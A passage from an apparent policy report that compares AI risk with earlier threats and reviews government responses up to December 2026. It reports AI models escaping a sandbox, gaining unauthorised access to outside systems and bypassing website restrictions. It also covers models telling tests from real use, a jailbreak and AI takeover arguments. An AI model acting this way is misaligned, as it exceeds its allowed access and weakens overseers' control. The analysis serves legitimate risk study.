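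Britain has part of such a system. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of the country's national response capabilities. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, no institution is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost little. NASA's long neglect of the asteroid search suggests that someone outside the lead institution should also check what it spends and achieves.

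## How does the evidence for AI risk compare with the earlier cases?

Warnings about AI combine several claims, and the evidence for them ranges from repeated tests to argument alone. One is that AI will help people carry out far more damaging cyberattacks, another is that it will help them make biological weapons, and a third is that people will lose control of AI systems, which will then act against human interests. Someone could reasonably accept the claim about cyberattacks and doubt the one about losing control.

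### Cyberattacks

The evidence is best for cyberattacks, because researchers can build a network and see whether an AI model breaks into it. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and found that it took over a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

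Two models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

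AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' networks, and a setup mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The test therefore shows that the models can get through a carefully built network on their own when nobody is defending it, but not whether they could avoid detection or do lasting damage.

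Other tests also found large gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents in an isolated laboratory took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to its industrial controls. Booz Allen, the consultancy that ran this test, sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in the result.

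Real attacks have been less impressive so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their tools were easy to detect. Part of the rise may also come from existing attackers adopting AI tools. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws.

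None of this measures the chance of a catastrophe. NotPetya, the 2017 attack often called the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage. A $1 trillion disaster would have to do a hundred times as much, probably by disabling power, payments or hospitals for a long time, and the attacker would have to want that outcome. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but probably won't change their goals, and most criminals want money. NCSC's *Cyber chief* does forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. People will be able to check that forecast by the end of 2028.

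### Biological weapons

Researchers can test a model on questions about dangerous germs, but they cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon with its help. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on difficult laboratory questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. These scores would be alarming if laboratory work depended mainly on written advice.

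A trial run by the research organisation Active Site suggests that it depends on more than that. The organisation randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks they attempted harmless tasks that resembled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

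The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner, but weaker evidence that the danger is small. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Later models are also much more capable, and a trained biologist might gain more from AI than a beginner would.

The claim that laboratory skill would lead to mass death is an inference. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. AI might remove some of the obstacles the cult faced, though nobody has measured how many. The threat's severity is easier to estimate than its probability, since past pandemics show how many people a new disease can kill.

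### Loss of control

Recent incidents show that AI models sometimes do things their developers did not intend. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Fadilpašić 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

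Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of Claude's work and found no other case as serious. Dividing the four cases by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate of misbehaviour, because Claude probably had no opportunity to reach a real system in most of those records. The search was also imperfect, since an earlier one had missed the fourth case and this time Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records that looked suspicious.

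Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less serious behaviour on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic considers the impact minimal and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases show that a developer cannot assume a model will stop when it meets a restriction. They look like shortcuts taken to finish a task rather than attempts to gain power over people.

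The claim that AI could permanently take power from humanity therefore still rests mostly on argument. The basic argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal would benefit from gaining more resources and preventing people from switching it off. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a detailed version in 2021. He divided the claim into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

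| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that has advanced skills and makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to make such AI safe than to make an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% |
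| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress since 2021 has made the first two steps more likely, but even if both were certain, the other four would give only about 10%. Tests of hacking ability mostly concern the first step, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence about the third and fourth. The fifth is almost impossible to test in advance. Sydney Brenner's method for assessing the risks of gene splicing also multiplied several estimates, but biologists could improve his estimates with experiments on bacteria and mice.

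*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys the objections to such arguments. The science writer Michael Shermer argues that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, and that breaking any link would prevent the disaster. This is a good reason to estimate each link separately, as Carlsmith did, but if each link is fairly likely, the overall risk can still be worrying. The chain may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Skeptics also commonly objected that superintelligent AI was hundreds of years away, which is much harder to believe now. Yampolskiy thinks the danger is real, but he conceded that the evidence about future systems was weaker because nobody could test them yet.

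### What forecasters expected

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster caused by AI that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

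In 2025 the Institute scored the forecasts that could already be checked and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median specialist expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On four measures of AI progress, the specialists had assigned an average probability of about 25% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters about 10%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who made better short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

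Testers have made similar mistakes. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer and has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts upwards this year, according to Thesis9. Current forecasts of what AI can do may also be too low. But people who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its danger. A superforecaster whose prediction about mathematics was ten years off may still be right that people will keep control of AI, or that better AI will strengthen defences as well as attacks.

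Whether the gap matters depends on the cost of the precaution. If the risk of extinction is spread evenly between 2022 and 2100, it is about 0.4% a decade on the specialists' estimate and 0.05% on the superforecasters'. The table shows how much of that risk a ten-year programme would have to remove to be worth its cost, using Shulman and Thornley's cautious values for American lives.

| Cost of the programme | Specialists' estimate | Superforecasters' estimate |
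|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 17% |
| $1 trillion | 22% | Impossible |

Both groups could therefore support spending $10 billion if they thought it would do a little good, but they would disagree about a measure that cost the economy $1 trillion, as a long pause in AI development might.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of more than 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues warn that governments may commit to measures that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies because the systems change faster than researchers can study them.

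Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to using estimates of extinction risk in policy at all. A reliable probability can come from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory, and neither exists for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and a good record of predicting elections or wars does not prove that someone can judge the risk of an unprecedented disaster. The objection is strong where a policy depends on the number, as in the last row of the table, but much weaker in the first row, where even a tenfold error would seldom change the decision.

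In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also argue that an AI system's abilities do not automatically give it power, since people decide what to connect it to. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by fixing vulnerable software, than restrict access to powerful models. They fear that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and make society more fragile.

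The evidence from cyberattacks partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The NCSC thinks that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. But Zero Energy followed many such practices, and the Astra models still broke in. One likely reason for the difference is that real attackers mostly use cheap, less capable models that anyone can download. In 2025 these lagged six to ten months behind the best models. AISI later found narrower gaps, though it cautioned that downloadable models might not keep up with the most recent advances. If they do, attackers could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra without any safeguards during 2027. Companies would then have only months to improve their defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that organisations change slowly.

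Other researchers are more critical of waiting. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong proof can itself lead to neglect, as it did with tobacco, and that governments should first require companies to disclose more. Price argues that doing nothing is also a choice, so officials have to work with rough probabilities. He noted in 2023 that AI had no institution with the authority to assess warnings the way NASA could for the space shuttle. AISI now does part of that job and has studied more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology (AISI).

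The case against waiting supports cheap precautions more than drastic ones, which officials would also be choosing on weak evidence.

### Where the comparisons fail

AI risk has no fixed date, like 1 January 2000 for Y2K, on which everyone will find out whether the danger is real. The closest parallel to Y2K is in cybersecurity, where organisations again have to search old software for faults. Unlike with Y2K, attackers are also looking for these faults, and one round of repairs is not enough.

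Astronomers could keep measuring one asteroid until its chance of hitting the Earth fell to nearly zero. AI researchers study a model for a few months before a more capable one replaces it, so their uncertainty may not shrink. Models can also behave differently when they are being watched, and according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, they now tell tests apart from real use more often. Inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq, which was known to have deceived them. Good behaviour in a test should therefore be treated as weaker evidence of safety, but still as evidence. Assuming that a dangerous model would always pass repeats the mistake of the analysts who took empty searches as proof of how well Iraq had hidden its laboratories.

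Pandemics have happened often enough to give a rough base rate, but there has never been an AI catastrophe. A few years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for other rare threats, because the models of 2023 could do much less than those of 2026.

Recombinant DNA is the closest match. In both cases, some of the people developing the technology warned of the danger before anyone had been hurt. They could describe how an accident might happen but didn't know how likely it was. AI companies have also adopted something like Asilomar's levels of containment. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general instruction, or can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems by itself.

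But the results have gone in opposite directions. Within a few years, experiments on *E. coli* K-12 made the feared epidemic look much less likely. In the roughly seven months between AISI's two tests, AI models went from sometimes taking over a weak network to reliably breaking into a strong one.

Stopping was also much easier for biologists. The 1974 pause cost little money, most laboratories depended on public grants, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. AI companies have invested enormous sums and may lose customers to a rival if they wait. At Asilomar, scientists postponed the experiments in their most dangerous category. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who wanted fuller access, although the model had reached the "Critical" level. Those precautions may be adequate, but they depend on OpenAI keeping control of the model.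 Biologists could weaken a bacterium so that it would die outside the laboratory, but someone who obtains a copy of an AI model can often remove its safeguards and run it anywhere.

Military competition makes restraint harder still. The FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups as well as criminals use Artex, one of the AI attack tools the NCSC is tracking. The biologists' agreement in the 1970s did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly using gene splicing to develop weapons. Governments have a more obvious reason to want the most capable AI than they had to want gene splicing then, and one country cannot easily verify that another has stopped developing AI.

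## What does the record predict for AI, and what have states done so far?

The earlier cases suggest six predictions about how governments will respond to warnings about AI. Anyone making these predictions now already knows much of what has happened since 2023, so they are not true forecasts. That makes it more important to say what evidence would count against each one.

| Prediction | Reason | What would count against it | Score, December 2026 |
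|---|---|---|---|
| Laws follow visible incidents | Officials ignore most warnings until something draws their attention | Major laws with no incident before them | Contradicted |
| Money follows an official or agency that owns the problem | Pandemic vaccine work survived quiet years once BARDA ran it | Agencies that own the problem but get little money | Too early to judge |
| Measurable harms draw action before speculative ones | Officials can defend a measure with test results | Stronger action on loss of control than on hacking | Supported |
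| Costs falling on a powerful industry favour neglect | Companies lobby, while the people a rule would protect seldom do | Costly national rules that the industry opposed | Supported in the United States |
| Rivalry between states can push security measures too far | A visible adversary makes a threat more frightening | Narrow, cheap measures even when a rival might gain | Supported by one case |
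| A serious miss brings a swing to alarm | Critics blame officials for the last mistake | A disaster followed by modest measures | Too early to judge |

### Laws came before accidents

Governments wrote most of their AI rules before the technology had caused a large-scale accident. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act came into force in August 2024. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. California passed a law on the most advanced, or "frontier", models in September 2025, and New York followed that December. Illinois has also enacted one, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets. In July 2026, after most of these rules had been adopted, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

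Displays of AI's abilities seem to have influenced states more than accidents have. ChatGPT became famous within weeks of its release in November 2022, and European lawmakers then expanded the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

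Claude Mythos Preview had a similar effect in 2026. In April Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the Trump administration about the danger that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine new models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a sharp change for a president who had opposed regulating AI.

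Governments acted in August on dates set before the July incidents, so the timing is not evidence that the incidents prompted them. The White House finished its testing framework weeks after AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but the June order had already set a deadline of 1 August. The European Commission gained power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, a date that lawmakers had fixed two years earlier.

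These laws may be mild, and perhaps only an accident will produce strict ones, but that is a different prediction from the original one.

Elections have changed policy more abruptly than incidents have. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, although nobody had shown in the meantime that the models were safer. Livermore wrote in 2022 that after a change of president, agency staff often have to start undoing their own work of the past several years. International attention also moved away from safety. The "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley was followed by an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, and the American and British governments both declined to sign the Paris declaration. None of the six predictions covers a change of government, which is a serious gap.

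### Who owns the problem, and what they spend

Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, AISI, that November. AISI has since had about £66 million a year. The United States announced an institute within NIST the same month, but Congress gave it at most $10 million for 2024. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

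| Threat | Government spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq war, with operations in Syria | About $1.8 trillion over 20 years | $90 billion |
| Pandemic influenza, American plan of 2005 | $6.1 billion over two years | $3 billion |
| Y2K, American federal systems | $8.5 billion over about five years | $1.7 billion |
| Asteroids, NASA in 2019 | $157 million | $157 million |
| AI, British institute | £66 million | About $88 million |
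| AI, American institute in 2024 | Up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Asteroids, NASA in the early 2000s | $4 million | $4 million |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the institutes account for only part of government spending on AI risk, which also includes classified American work. The asteroid search is the fairest comparison because the institutes also spend most of their money looking for a danger. The American institute started with more money than NASA's first asteroid search, but less than a tenth of what NASA was spending on asteroids by 2019.

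Even a fairly low estimate of the risk would justify more spending on testing. If the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is right, a ten-year programme costing $100 million a year, ten times the American institute's initial budget, would need to remove only 0.2% of the risk to be worth its cost. If their estimate is ten times too high, the programme would need to remove 2%. A government that refuses to spend this much must believe that testing hardly lowers the risk. That government might be right, because a test helps only if someone acts on the result, and neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model.

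The two institutes give conflicting evidence about whether making an institution responsible for a threat brings it funding. Both were responsible for testing advanced models, but the British one had almost nine times as much money. In Britain, the money also came before the permanent institute, with the prime minister's support. It will take several more budgets, including some in quiet years, to see whether having an institute protects the funding.

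Being responsible for testing AI models is also different from being responsible for managing a crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping control, a foreign power stealing a model, and someone using a public model to make a biological weapon. It found that responsibilities needed to be clearer and that the National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risk. It recommended regular drills, a dedicated emergency unit, and government inspectors inside AI companies, like those at nuclear plants. The June 2026 order fills a small part of this gap by giving the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, a classified process for measuring what models can do.

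Britain's planning has a different weakness. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or are less likely than one in 100,000 a year. The worst AI scenarios are likely enough to be included. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, spread evenly, comes to about one in 20,000 a year, five times the probability limit. But the two-year limit probably would exclude them, because most people who worry about extinction expect the danger to come from later, more capable systems. A two-year horizon suits floods and strikes, but it's too short for a threat that may take longer to prepare for.

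### Hacking before loss of control

Governments have acted most firmly on hacking, for which they have the best evidence. The June order is mainly about cybersecurity, and the White House framework is for testing models' hacking ability. No government has built anything comparable for the danger that AI will escape human control.

That danger does appear in the newer laws. California's law covers the risk that a model will evade its developer's control and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. But companies assess these risks themselves, mostly by methods they choose.

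Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that existing rules deal with separate harms such as fraud and loss of privacy but not with human extinction. They describe Biden's order as limited to issues such as disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, which is a little unfair because it also dealt with biological weapons. Their broader point was sound when they made it, and the later rules address it in writing but not in practice.

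China also started with harms that officials could easily identify, though for its own reasons. Its 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many services must pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. The government recognised loss of control as a risk in a safety framework published that month, but the framework is not binding.

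Hacking ability is the nearer danger and the easier one to measure, so a government that followed the evidence perfectly would also have dealt with it first. But governments would be neglecting loss of control if they kept waiting for the same kind of evidence about it, since they can't test it in the same way.

### What the industry could stop

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut down their models. Many technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a lighter law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act,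 the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year.

AEI argues that disclosure is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but it would be a poor reason to stop there if the disclosures showed a danger.

The June order shows the industry's influence most clearly. Trump withdrew an earlier version over worries that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* adds that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Under the final version, companies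 may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also rules out compulsory licensing, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies had complained about the burden, but the technical standards they needed were also behind schedule. The proposal did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most for catastrophic risk.

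The longest American dispute is over whether Congress should override state laws on AI. Supporters of an override say companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. By November Republicans were trying again (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

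Two drafts in 2026 offered national AI rules in exchange for limits on state laws. The first, which a Republican and a Democrat in the House published in June, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of four leading companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In the second draft, which went further, Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws but also give companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

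Overriding state laws is therefore not always a step towards neglect. The Senate draft would give the federal government more power over AI companies than the states have taken for themselves. Freezing state laws without replacing them, however, would be a step towards neglect. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but national safety rules for advanced models were still only proposals.

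American national policy fits the prediction about industry well. The state laws fit it less well, since three states acted despite opposition from much of the industry. But those states passed only rules that were fairly cheap to follow, and the industry was divided, with Anthropic supporting California's second bill. China's large AI industry did not prevent binding rules, probably because companies there have less power to resist the government. A successful lobbying campaign also doesn't prove that a government neglected a threat, because some of the measures that companies defeated may not have been worth adopting.

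### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out compulsory licensing, his administration imposed a much harsher restriction on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's order unprecedented.

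According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. White House officials worried that China might use it. Two weeks later the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith (2026), *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review (Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

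The cost alone does not show that this was an overreaction. Suppose the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million and halved the chance that someone would use the models to carry out an attack. If the attack would have done $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya did, the shutdown was worth its cost only if the chance without it was above 10%. For a $1 trillion attack, the chance would only have to be above 0.1%. Officials who had just read a report of a working jailbreak could have defended an estimate above 0.1%.

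The scope of the order is harder to defend. A jailbreak works as well for a foreign criminal as for an American one, so nationality was a poor way to decide who could use the models. The order also locked out foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguards, and companies that could have used the models to find flaws in their own software. Requiring Anthropic to fix the weakness or suspend the affected functions would have addressed the danger more directly. On the public evidence the order was an overreaction, although officials may have had reasons they did not disclose. They reviewed the decision and reversed it within three weeks, unlike the leaders who took the United States into Iraq.

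This case supports the prediction that rivalry "can" push security measures too far, but the word "can" makes that prediction easy to satisfy. Rivalry has also had the opposite effect. Worries about competitiveness weakened the order of 2 June, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China. An American government that fears falling behind China may leave its own companies alone, then overreact when it thinks China might get what they have made.

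### After the summer's incidents

Regulators responded to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic with powers they already had. In October, the European Commission asked both companies for information, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes as the first test of the EU's new rules. On 4 December, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could begin this month or in January, but a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far.

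The AI Act may not cover the escapes, because it exempts research and the models escaped while the companies were testing them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about this. If the exemption applies, the EU's law on dangerous models does not cover them during testing, when developers know least about what they will do.

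In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. A consumer protection agency can punish a company for misleading its customers about safety, but that is an indirect way to deal with a danger that mostly threatens people who aren't its customers.

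The incidents did little lasting damage as far as anyone has reported, and officials mostly responded by asking questions, so states have not swung to alarm. A real test of the prediction would need a serious miss, such as an AI-assisted attack that cut off electricity to a large city for weeks. Blame would probably be intense, because so many people have publicly warned of such an attack. The agencies that tested the model would be obvious targets for that blame, as the intelligence agencies were after September 2001.

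The public is already worried. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people were more nervous in Europe and North America and more excited in Asia and Latin America.

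These answers do not show what people would give up for safety. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about human survival while thinking the risk is tiny, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs or schools. The polls do suggest that the public would support American leaders who wanted stricter rules, so voter opposition is not the main reason the June order was voluntary. They also suggest that an accident or a serious miss would alarm the public, which already distrusts the technology.

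### What companies did by choice

AI companies have taken some of the strongest precautions since 2023 voluntarily. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, though no law required it to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they considered intolerable and what they would do as a model approached it. Mengesha and colleagues call such promises "if-then commitments" and see an advantage in them, because a company can agree to act when a model reaches a certain ability without predicting when that will happen.

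They also point out that companies set different thresholds, that outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one, and that a company under pressure from rivals may abandon its commitments. A government that relied on these commitments would need to know beforehand who would act when a model crossed a threshold, and with what legal authority.

Governments don't deserve credit for this restraint. The same applies to the White House framework, because when a company shares a model before release, the government gains information but the company makes the decision. State laws fall between voluntary action by companies and decisions by government. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can enforce promises that were once voluntary, though each company still decides most of what it promises.

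### Too much or too little?

Those who see overreaction can point to the June shutdown and the growing number of overlapping rules. A company may now have to satisfy three American states, the EU and the FTC, and Anthropic says the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. If the feared disasters never come, all of this will have slowed a technology that could speed up medical research and help defenders repair software. But apart from the shutdown, the measures aimed specifically at catastrophic risk have been a light burden. They mostly require companies to write down, publish and report things that careful companies would have recorded anyway.

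Critics who think states are neglecting the threat consider the June order far too weak. California Insider quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who welcomed the president's admission that AI was a real threat but said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that states are breaking international law. They think the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody can agree on its probability. As with other uses of the principle, this might establish a duty to act but not how much action is required, so a government could claim to have met the duty by passing a disclosure law.

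The argument that states have neglected the threat is strongest on money and planning, where even low estimates of the risk would justify small sums. It is less clear for compulsory testing. Suppose a compulsory 30-day review delayed ten models a year, at a cost of $100 million each, and cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The review would be worth its cost if the yearly chance of that disaster was above 1%. An official who put the chance at 0.1% could reasonably refuse to require it. If the government ran its tests while the company was finishing its own, the delay might cost only a tenth as much, and the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

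How much a review would achieve depends on how good the tests are, which outsiders cannot judge either. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The details of a test for hacking ability could help attackers, so there are good reasons to hide them. There is much less reason to hide which companies take part or what the government would do if a model failed.
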